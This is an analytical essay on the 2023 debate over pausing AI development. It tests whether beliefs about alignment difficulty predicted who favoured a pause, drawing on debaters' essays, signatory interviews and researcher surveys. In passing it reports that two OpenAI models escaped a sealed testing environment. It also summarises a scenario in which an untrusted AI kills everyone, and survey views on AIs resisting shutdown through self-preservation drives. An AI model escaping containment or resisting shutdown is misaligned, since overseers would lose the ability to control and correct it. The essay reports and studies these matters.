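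| Risk if launched now | Risk needed after a two-year delay | Risk needed after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 0.3% | No reduction is enough |
| 20% | Below 16% | No reduction is enough |
| 50% | Below 48% | Below 37% |
| 90% | Just under 90% | Below 88% |

A ten-year pause is therefore a very bad choice for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and counts only people alive today, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. For someone who puts the risk at 90 percent, the pause is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Pessimists lose less by waiting because they don't expect most people to survive an early launch and enjoy its benefits.

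Bostrom found that the best delay was usually under ten years, unless the risk was very high and safety research was slow. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they can build AGI (AI that can do most of what people can), then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This resembles the surgical pause much more than an immediate halt. He warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He also noted in a preface that he had left out the analysis from the perspective of reducing existential risk, so the paper doesn't retract *Astronomical Waste*.

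Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. But if AI never came, he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that within a century people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela", because of engineered diseases, economic stagnation, falling birth rates and worsening governments. He still thought a short, well-designed pause could make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks, so he didn't conclude that everyone should build AI as fast as possible.

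Alexander's numbers support that conclusion. If the 50 percent risk were spread evenly over the century, a five-year pause would expose people to about 3.4 percentage points of it. The pause would be worth it if it cut the risk from AI from 20 percent to below about 17 percent. Alexander also expected the other problems to take generations to reach a crisis, so the risk in the first five years would be even lower. A permanent ban looks much worse on the same numbers.

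Heninger thought that none of the problems Alexander raised had close to a 50 percent chance of causing ruin, and that avoiding them wasn't worth a 20 percent risk of extinction. He expected life without advanced AI to keep improving through progress in fields such as fusion and space travel. The anonymous researcher made a similar point against Barnett's worry about permanent stagnation, suggesting that people could still enhance human abilities or learn to emulate brains on computers. Elmore complained that Alexander treated AI development too much as the default. She wanted him to consider what people should do if alignment never works, in which case a delay would postpone no benefits.

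## Beliefs and positions among signatories, critics and surveyed researchers

According to Manheim's rule, optimists about alignment oppose pausing and pessimists mostly don't. He based it on about ten people, all of whom took the risk from AI seriously. The people who signed or criticized the March letter were much more varied. Many signatories didn't expect an AI takeover, and one of the letter's best-known critics refused to sign because he thought it far too mild.

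### Why people signed

In spring 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They describe the work in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for a university course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, plus nearly all the early ones connected to MIT. The 143 emails brought 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Respondents lived on five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

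Most of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents had not signed the letter out of fear that AI would wipe people out. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that one respondent saw in parts of the letter, and only a few shared the Future of Life Institute's focus on existential risk. Struckman and Kupiec did not count how many people signed for each reason, so exact proportions are not available.

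Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory hadn't read all of it. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

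The interviewees worried about propaganda, scams, people's attachment to chatbots, badly paid data workers and the growing power of a few companies, and most mentioned job losses. None of these problems requires a misaligned AI, since a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still write propaganda or replace an employee. Someone who expects alignment to go well can therefore consistently sign a letter asking for a pause.

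Alignment was still part of the concern. Struckman and Kupiec traced nearly all the fears to the fact that nobody fully understood how the models reached their decisions. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a system will optimise whatever objective its designers specify, and that they can't know beforehand what it will come up with. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, thought people might get only one chance to do this right. Many of the signatories, then, doubted that developers could control their systems but did not expect extinction. Their pessimism about current engineering was a weaker belief than the pessimism Manheim had in mind.

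The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Vardi said "doomsday is not upon us" and wanted people to deal with present dangers. But he was also one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

James Koppel, a software researcher who did fear extinction, took the strongest position. He thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to try. By that standard, Belrose's estimate of 1–2 percent would justify the pause she opposed. The two could have agreed about how hard alignment is and still taken opposite sides, because they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable.

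The interviews are good evidence that a signature was a poor guide to what someone believed. They can't show whether fear of losing control made people more likely to sign, because Struckman and Kupiec wrote only to people who had signed. If 20 percent of signatories had this fear but only 2 percent of those who declined did, most signatories would have signed for some other reason, but the fear would still be a strong predictor of signing. Finding out would require asking the same questions of people who received the letter and declined to sign it.

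### Present harms as a reason to sign and a reason to refuse

The Institute's letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the ethical problems of large language models, and several of the paper's authors were unhappy about this. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters. She called ignoring "active harms right now" a privilege that some people don't have. Fortune reported that her co-author Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the letter fed the hype about AI while claiming to warn of its dangers.

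Mitchell and Vardi both cared more about present harms than about doomsday. Vardi signed the letter and valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market, but Mitchell attacked it because she thought it pulled attention towards the wrong problems. They disagreed about how the letter would affect public debate, and neither needed a view on alignment to reach their conclusion.

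The AI Snake Oil blog post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* takes a position between theirs. It accepts that AI poses real misinformation, labor and safety risks, but argues that the letter misdescribes them.

The critics didn't have much in common either. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, was enthusiastic about AI, while Bender was sceptical of it. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, his newsletter about the pause letter, he wrote that the technology was improving lives every day and that "AI doomsayers" had captured the popular imagination. But he also argued that talk of runaway AI distracts people from bias, job losses and concentrated power, and he thanked Bender for her line-by-line criticism of the letter.

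### Six months as too little and too much

Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, he said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed (Yudkowsky, 2023).

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it wouldn't kill literally everyone, could easily take half as long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would provide about a sixtieth of the time needed. He also thought that nobody would survive a first failure, so there would be no chance to learn from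 it.

He therefore wanted a worldwide halt with no exceptions, even for governments or armies. If he could write the laws himself, he might exempt AI trained only on biology, without text from the internet, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

Ng discussed the letter in April 2023 with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, in a conversation transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. Ng supposed that human-level AI might be 30 or 50 years away, and he saw no point in a pause because he couldn't see how stopping for the first few months would help with the remaining 49 and a half years. Yudkowsky also thought six months was tiny compared with the work remaining, but he wanted to stop for decades because he believed little time was left.

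LeCun thought it very unlikely that people could be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but not clever enough to give it good objectives. He believed that humans want to dominate each other because they are a social species, and that an AI would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. He admitted that the models of 2023 were hard to control, but he expected future systems to use different designs, and he compared discussing their safety already to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car.

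LeCun's and Yudkowsky's views fit Manheim's rule as well as anyone's. LeCun expected alignment to succeed and opposed even a short pause, while Yudkowsky expected it to fail and wanted a complete halt.

LeCun also opposed a pause for reasons that didn't depend on alignment. He called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for the region's intellectual decline. He was happy for governments to regulate products, as they do with drugs and aeroplanes, but not research. When someone in the audience asked what would make a pause a good idea, he replied that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product. He would still not ban AI research, and he named nothing that would lead him to support a general halt.

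He was also fairly sympathetic to many of the signatories. He guessed that few of them believed in a sudden AI takeover, which is close to what Struckman and Kupiec found, and he agreed with the rest that there were real harms. He wanted to fix those harms through product rules and better technology. Ng supported more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. The letter had also called for auditing and public funding, so even its firm opponents accepted some of what it wanted done during a pause.

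On technical grounds, Ng mainly disagreed with the comparison to the 1975 Asilomar conference. He said microbes from a DNA experiment could plausibly escape and start an epidemic, whereas an AI would have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. He thought this implausible for decades and perhaps centuries.

Fortune (2023) reported that the British computing society BCS had called the proposed pause unrealistic and helpful to bad actors, and that the signatories of a letter BCS organised in July strongly disagreed with predictions of doom.

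### How readers reacted to Yudkowsky

Commenters on the EA Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued mostly about Yudkowsky's proposal that countries accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. One commenter wrote that this made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, as the commenter believed Yudkowsky did, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like the commenter, put it below 20 percent.

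The commenter feared advanced AI and supported international treaties, so the two disagreed mainly about how likely doom was. That disagreement matters a great deal for a policy that risks nuclear war, but much less for a mild slowdown, which both could support.

Another commenter sent the essay to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One of them found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but noticed that experts took the possibility seriously and so concluded that it made sense to slow development drastically. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but this one shows that a person can reach a strong position on pausing by trusting experts, without having their own view about alignment.

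### Altman and the people building AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI is the clearest example of how someone could fear AI without supporting a pause. Early in 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) noted that the statement's signatories included many leading figures who had not signed the March letter.

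The May statement was easier for a developer to sign because it didn't call for any specific action. A person could agree that extinction was a serious risk and conclude that careful companies should get to advanced AI first. If Altman was right that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models, a halt would also slow safety work, and fear of misaligned AI would be a reason to continue development. Nobody can tell from Altman's public statements how much of his position came from this belief and how much from running the company.

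Developers have since become more open to slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed-off testing environment, a much smaller escape than the one Ng had dismissed.

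The employees asked for the tools to slow AI development, which is different from asking for a slowdown now. A supporter of a conditional pause would want such tools, and so would someone who hoped never to use them. But the employees accepted that governments might need to control the speed of AI development, an idea LeCun and Ng had rejected in 2023.

### What AI researchers said about speed

Public figures are a biased sample because journalists and organisers look for people with strong opinions. Surveys can reach researchers who have never written an essay about AI risk.

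The largest survey took place in October 2023, a few weeks after the EA Forum debate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, or 15 percent of those they reached. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Another 661 estimated the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10 percent, although the question covered only one of the ways it might happen, so the wording affected the answers.

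Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-seven percent thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 54 percent thought it very important or among the most important in the field.

Grace and colleagues then asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future.

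| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| No change | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Among respondents, 34.7 percent wanted slower progress and 38.4 percent wanted faster progress. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let China or careless developers catch up. Even so, fewer than one in twenty wanted much slower progress, a less drastic change than a full stop. By contrast, 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

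Grace and colleagues reported the answers on risk and on speed separately, without a correlation between them, but the totals limit how closely the two could match. About 51 percent of those who answered the question about control put the risk at 10 percent or more. Even if the 35 percent who wanted slower progress all belonged to this group, 16 percent of all respondents would have seen at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still not wanted to slow down. That is about a third of the worried group, and it is the minimum, give or take some sampling error. The true figure could be far higher, since the totals are equally compatible with no link between the answers.

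This suggests that worrying about AI does not always lead people to want a slowdown. Many respondents were also both optimistic and worried. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, nearly half gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

These answers are now three years old, and researchers' views change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

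### A survey that linked the two beliefs

A smaller survey, Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did compare people's views of AI's danger with how fast they wanted it developed. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. Respondents chose between never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

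People who took the risk more seriously tended to want AGI later. Field describes this as one of the strongest correlations in the data but doesn't give its size in the text. Field's diagram of linked beliefs includes only correlations of at least 0.25, which is a low bar because at 0.25 one belief accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

Respondents who wanted AGI soon differed widely from those who never wanted it on whether AI can be controlled. The survey asked respondents to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This gap of 1.6 points is larger than the whole sample's standard deviation of 1.32.

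Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. They also preferred to build AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and favoured more caution. LeCun would fit well in the first cluster and Yudkowsky in the second.

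This is the most direct support for Manheim's claim outside the EA Forum, but it has weaknesses. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They were much more worried than the other respondents and mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Combining two such different groups can produce a correlation even if the beliefs are unrelated within each group.

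People who already care about AI risk may also have been more likely to answer. A survey of the audience at a Harvard event shows how much this can matter. Its organisers adapted the extinction question from Grace and colleagues' survey, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the median among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and also to changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress.

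Beliefs about timing also complicate Field's result. Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and this answer correlated closely with their other beliefs. As with Ng, some may have been relaxed about speed because they thought there was plenty of time rather than because they expected alignment to be easy.

Field suspected that much of the scepticism came from not knowing the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

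The survey included an experiment to test whether reading a passage would change respondents' minds. Each participant read one of four passages, which included an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell, a vivid account of the near future, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large change.

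## How well beliefs predicted the debaters' positions, then and since

At the start of the debate, Manheim wrote in *What's in a Pause?* that there seemed to be a strong consensus that future AI could be very bad. Six days later, in his second essay, he said he had been very surprised to find people who expected AI to be safe by default. He concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and that people optimistic about alignment opposed pausing.

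He said less about the pessimists, only that most were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Adding the prediction that pessimists would favour some kind of halt or binding limit makes his claim easier to test. He fits that prediction himself, though he was only a moderate pessimist. He thought alignment might be easy if researchers, companies and governments gave it enough attention, but he didn't want to bet everyone's lives on it.

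### Checking the nine participants

The table compares what the nine published participants believed with what they wanted. A dash means the person's view on that point isn't clear. Shlegeris and the anonymous professor published no essays, so they are left out.

| Participant | Is alignment hard? | Is overhang a danger? | Does safety research need stronger models? | Position | Fits Manheim's claim? |
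|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | No; 1–2% risk of catastrophe | Yes, very much | Yes | Against a pause | Yes |
| Barnett | Probably not | Yes, especially after a long pause | – | Against a long pause, unsure about a brief one | Yes |
| Manheim | Probably | Yes, after a fixed-term pause | Sceptical | Ban on unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4 | Yes |
| Bensinger | Yes, extremely | – | – | Long worldwide halt | Yes |
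| Elmore | It may be impossible | Acknowledged the objection | – | Indefinite global pause | Yes |
| Stein-Perlman | Harder than Belrose thinks | Yes, but less than people assume | They help | High ceiling that rises each year | Partly |
| Anonymous researcher | No clear estimate, but rejects near-certain doom | Yes, but less after a later pause | They help a great deal | Conditional pause | Unclear |
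| Pope | Probably not | – | – | No clear position on a pause | Unclear |
| Larsen | – | – | – | Licensing and emergency powers | Unclear |

Five of the nine debaters took the position that their beliefs about alignment would predict, and none of the others clearly contradicts the pattern. No optimist about alignment asked for a halt, and no pessimist opposed every limit on training.

Five people is a very small sample, though. Two of them opposed a pause and three wanted a halt or a ban. Only one of the ten possible pairs from this group is the two optimists, Belrose and Barnett, so the match would be this good one time in ten even if beliefs about alignment had nothing to do with positions.

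Some participants did think this belief drove the disagreement. A commenter on Barnett's essay wrote that if unchecked AI wasn't going to kill everyone, the case for a pause became weak and perhaps untenable. Barnett agreed that this was probably the main crux for many people. The commenter also wished everyone had argued from the same assumption about doom, because essays that start from different assumptions are hard to compare.

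Of the other beliefs in the table, worry about overhang was a nearly useless predictor because people on all sides shared it. The belief that safety research benefits from stronger models predicted positions well. Belrose, Stein-Perlman and the anonymous researcher all held it, and none of them wanted to stop at GPT-4's level. Manheim doubted it and wanted to stop there until an international body could review anything larger. Karnofsky, who wasn't one of the invited participants, thought researchers could still learn a huge amount from existing models, and ideally he would have paused immediately.

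That belief seems to have predicted whether people wanted to stop *now*, which is slightly different from whether they ever wanted to stop. It is hard to say which of the two beliefs mattered more, because there were so few debaters and, for some of them, both beliefs predicted the same position.

The EA Forum's index of the debate also lists essays by people West hadn't invited. One of these essays, by Greg Colbourn, has a title that could serve as a summary of Manheim's claim. It begins "Timelines are short, p(doom) is high" and continues with a call for a global stop. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) But Scher, whose essay is also in the index, put the chance of doom at about 40 percent and still doubted that getting dangerous AI later would be better.

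### People who are hard to place

The anonymous researcher read Belrose's case for optimism and didn't understand why it mattered. The researcher wrote that becoming significantly more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change their opinions on pausing, which depended on whether a pause would let people do better than they otherwise would.

The researcher made an exception for extreme views. People who are very confident that alignment will work out may care more about getting AI's benefits sooner. People who are extremely confident that it won't may want a permanent halt even if they have little hope of getting one. If this is right, Manheim's claim should hold for people like Belrose and Bensinger, but we can infer much less from it about anyone in between, which roughly matches the table.

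Another commenter guessed that the main disagreement with the researcher was about how fast AI would take off, and a smaller one was about how soon it would arrive. The researcher replied that the case for a conditional pause didn't depend on takeoff speed, because tests should trigger the halt well before AI could automate a fifth of human tasks. Short timelines, the researcher said, if anything strengthened the case, because a conditional pause would be much easier to build support for. Although the commenter had read the essay carefully and thought hard about both subjects, they picked two beliefs that the researcher said weren't cruxes.

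Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he was conflicted about pausing and, on 17 September, that he couldn't see what optimism about alignment had to do with it. Barnett's essay came out two days later, and Stein-Perlman offered a possible answer in the comments. He supposed that Barnett was much less worried than he was about AI killing or disempowering everyone, and therefore gave more weight to other dangers, such as totalitarianism.

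In the same thread, Stein-Perlman said that some policies were better than an indefinite pause, but that campaigning for an indefinite pause would do more good than harm. Barnett objected that people shouldn't advocate bad policies expecting to fail and get something good instead. Stein-Perlman replied that he had never called an indefinite pause bad, and that campaigning for something bad can sometimes have good results. He can therefore look like a moderate or a strong supporter of a pause, depending on whether the question is which policy is best or which is best to campaign for.

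Predicting Karnofsky's position takes more than two answers. He put the risk at 10–90 percent, and even the bottom of that range is five times the top of Belrose's. As Manheim would predict, he said that the world would pause if everyone shared his views. But in *We're Not Ready* he supported an American moratorium only tentatively, with "very low confidence". He was also undecided about whether he should campaign for any particular policy, though he thought somebody should try, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised.

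He hesitated because he couldn't tell which kind of pause a campaign would produce, and a badly designed one might increase the risk. The very wide range of his risk estimate doesn't explain the hesitation, since a pause that reliably reduced the risk and did little harm would be worth having whether the risk was 10 percent or 90 percent.

Pope was an optimist about controlling AI, so Manheim's claim implies that he should have opposed pauses. But the anonymous researcher read Pope's essay and couldn't tell whether it recommended against them. Pope's optimism also made him afraid of AI in a dictator's hands, and his view of any particular pause depended on whose progress it would slow. Alexander described him in *Pause For Thought* as "skew to most of the other people in this debate" because he mainly wanted to limit the concentration of power.

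Alexander's position was about what his beliefs would predict. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause. He wanted a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one that wouldn't leave America behind hostile countries. But he also feared what would happen to civilisation without AI, and this second belief made him wary of a long halt.

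### How the debate exaggerated the match

Manheim was generalising from a group that West had chosen. In *Debate series*, West (2023) named the eleven people he had invited. When a reader pointed out that none of them seemed to represent public campaigning, West replied that he expected Elmore to do so. Choosing people to represent viewpoints is a sensible way to organise a debate, but those people are likely to hold unusually clear-cut versions of the viewpoints.

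In a hypothetical group of 50 optimists and 50 pessimists about alignment, all of whom worry about AI, 30 of the pessimists want a pause and 30 of the optimists oppose one. Someone who guessed each person's position from their beliefs about alignment would be right 60 percent of the time, only a little better than tossing a coin. But if an organiser invited five people from each of these groups of 30, because their views were the easiest to explain, the guesses would be right for all ten.

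The choice of participants may also have hidden part of the connection between beliefs and positions. Everyone West invited took catastrophic risk seriously, so the debate included nobody like LeCun, who thought an AI takeover very unlikely and opposed even a six-month pause. Including people like him would have made the connection look stronger. Field's survey found that people who took the risk more seriously tended to want advanced AI to be developed later, though its sample also had problems.

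In their essays, the debaters also had a reason to mention beliefs that supported their conclusions, as Belrose did with her optimism about alignment in her essay against pausing. Someone who shared her fear of an overhang but thought alignment was very hard could have written a similar essay without mentioning alignment.

Several of the exceptions to Manheim's claim appeared in the comments, where people had less control over the subject. Byrnes and Leong both used comments to disclose their doubts about a pause, Byrnes at the end of a long one criticising Belrose's essay.

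### Whether overhang was Belrose's real objection

On the first day, in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that Belrose had reached her conclusion first and looked for arguments afterwards. He said that he detected a "missing mood". Someone who wanted more time for safety research but expected a pause to backfire ought to feel torn and look for other ways to gain time, he argued, and he saw no sign of her doing either.

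He suggested testing this by checking whether Belrose also opposed ways to slow AI without a pause, such as labs keeping their research private or the US denying other countries the chips they need. If she did, he would doubt that overhang was her "true rejection", meaning the objection actually behind her position.

This kind of test is useful because it separates objections that usually come together. Someone who mainly fears a sudden jump after a pause should object less to other kinds of slowdown, while someone who simply dislikes slowing AI should object to them about as much as to a pause.

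Belrose's beliefs predicted her positions fairly well. She was open to slowing AI development in other countries and to regulation based on danger tests, though she leaned towards letting labs publish their research. She told Stein-Perlman that slowing AI in general was more reasonable than a moratorium and a bit harder to argue against. She thought the overhang problem still applied to a slowdown, but less acutely. Her weaker opposition to a slowdown is what we would expect if the overhang was one of her real reasons for opposing a moratorium.

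Titotal, another commenter, thought talk of missing moods could be used to pressure people into changing sides. If Belrose sincerely believed a pause could push the world into catastrophe, she had no reason to sympathise with it or propose a better version. Showing that someone is biased also doesn't make their arguments wrong. Byrnes added that Belrose's attitude was consistent with her other views, because she thought alignment was going well and so had little reason to wish for more time.

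Byrnes's point limits what readers can infer from the missing mood, because a sincere optimist and a person making excuses would both write an essay with little regret in it.

Belrose also had two objections, either of which she considered sufficient. She said she had tried to make this very clear at one point in her essay's several major revisions, but other changes took priority. Manheim still found her position unclear and asked whether she opposed international limits on dangerously large models because she thought they were impossible or because she didn't want them. She replied, "My opposition is disjunctive!", meaning both.

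Having two reasons for a position makes it hard to test, though it isn't dishonest. If Manheim had convinced her that a global pause was possible, she would still have opposed it because of tyranny. To him, that could have looked just like switching to a new excuse.

She should have become less confident even if she kept the same conclusion. Suppose someone has two independent objections to a policy, each 80 percent likely to be correct, and either would be enough to reject it. The chance that at least one is correct is 96 percent. If a critic completely refutes one, the chance falls to 80 percent, so the person should still reject the policy but be noticeably less sure. Someone who is just as confident after an objection is refuted probably wasn't relying on it much. The debaters rarely said how confident they were, before or after, so readers can't check this.

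### Starting assumptions and private interests

Barnett openly started from a presumption in favour of innovation. He pointed out that most effective altruists he knew also wanted looser government control of technologies such as nuclear power, but had made an exception for AI. He didn't think the arguments for that exception were good enough.

Karnofsky held almost the same general view. His strong default was to think that scientific and technological progress is good and that worries about it are overblown. But he thought AI was a big exception because it could transform the world so quickly and radically. These two cases support Manheim better than most of the table does, because the men shared a general outlook but disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

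Karnofsky also had money at stake. Colbourn asked him how far his conflicts of interest explained why he preferred responsible scaling policies to an immediate pause. That is a fair question about the compromise he chose, which let Anthropic and OpenAI continue. But his interests can't easily explain why he said that an ideal world would stop both companies' main work, which makes that statement more convincing.

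Some people may have kept quiet about such views. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported something milder to protect their influence. They called this lying, and said that it made the few people who openly asked for a stop look like a fringe and that AI companies used it against them.

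If they were right, the public record would understate the connection between pessimism and wanting a halt, because some pessimists would be asking for much less than they wanted. But their evidence was mostly private conversations, which nobody else can check. One commenter replied that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most people at the criticised organisations believed that progress should stop, and worried that the essay would lead people to treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty.

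People can also exaggerate in the other direction. A reader of West's announcement wrote that asking for a pause shows the public that someone is extremely serious about the risk, and that it is hard to talk about extinction without asking for one. Someone could support a pause partly for that reason while expecting little from the policy itself.

### Whether evidence changes minds

A better test of whether a belief matters is whether someone's position changes when the belief does. Manheim expected such changes, because he thought evidence would keep arriving and people would eventually agree if they stayed curious about the truth.

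But he didn't want governments to wait for that. Treaties take years to negotiate, and he said waiting until even the sceptics were convinced would be like the world's slow response to global warming. It would also be much easier to abandon a treaty that turned out to be unnecessary than to arrange one in a hurry.

Tom McGrath was less hopeful about agreement. He noticed that some of the debaters' most important beliefs were about dangers that might not appear in current systems. If people treat such beliefs as untestable and act on them anyway, he wrote, disagreements about facts turn into conflicts where each side can only campaign for what it wants, because no better evidence is coming that could change anyone's mind. He was sad to see this happening on Twitter.

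Joe Collman answered that a test is worth running only if its expected benefits exceed its risks. He thought the direct test of some claims about advanced AI is to build the system and see what happens, which might be too dangerous. In such cases, he wanted people to be more willing to change their minds based on indirect evidence.

McGrath was also one of the few people to say what would change his mind. Under West's announcement, he wrote that he was sceptical of much AI regulation but could easily imagine test results that would convince him. If more debaters had written down such results, readers could now check whether any had occurred. Chris Leong made a similar suggestion, that two people with opposing views summarise the debate together.

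Changes of mind during the debate week offer a few small tests of how well beliefs predicted positions. Manheim conceded points to Monroe and Barnett about which kinds of pause were likely, and Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. His overall position stayed the same, so it did not depend on those beliefs. Leong moved against a pause because of what he had learned about pauses, though he still thought alignment might be very hard.

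### What the debaters did afterwards

Most of the best-known participants kept both their beliefs and their positions, so the three years since the debate are less informative than Manheim hoped.

Belrose and Pope continued to make the optimistic case together. *AI is easy to control* (2023) put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) developed the objection Belrose had made to Hubinger during the debate. Bensinger's side also kept its position. Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which predicted that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it and called for an international halt.

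Barnett went further in the direction he had already chosen. In 2025 he helped found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

An optimist about alignment might well start the same company, but so might someone who accepted Barnett's argument about how delay harms people alive today without becoming more optimistic about alignment.

Larsen moved the other way, from licensing in 2023 to the 2026 plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. It is hard to say whether alignment was the reason, because his view of its difficulty was unclear to begin with.

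Alexander and Larsen had also worked together on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing against China with an AI it can't trust, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems that are easier to monitor, and humanity survives. The second ending is quite close to the surgical pause that Alexander had been willing to consider in 2023, though the writers didn't offer it as a recommendation.

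Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, although he had said that an ideal world would halt all work of the kind it does. The move doesn't necessarily mean his views changed much, because he had never expected that halt and had spent much of 2023 helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies.

Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and remained worried about AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he personally put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. Both judgements fit the conditional approach he supported in 2023. Someone who knew only his long-term estimate would probably expect him to want an immediate halt.

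The people at the extremes kept their positions, while those nearer the middle mostly acted on their views about timing, politics and which organisations could do some good. None of them clearly changed their mind about alignment and then about pausing.

### Amodei's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't take part in the debate, but his position has visibly changed since. According to Leahy and Gabe, he used Anthropic's scaling policy in 2023 to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They were hostile to him and were summarising what he had said, but the policy did offer an alternative to a moratorium.

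Amodei wasn't an optimist on Belrose's scale. A commenter on their essay reported that he had implied in a recent podcast that the chance of catastrophe was between 10 and 25 percent, though this wasn't a clear, dated forecast. That range includes Alexander's 20 percent. The commenter couldn't make sense of Amodei's position without guessing at other beliefs he might hold, and Manheim's claim does little to explain it either.

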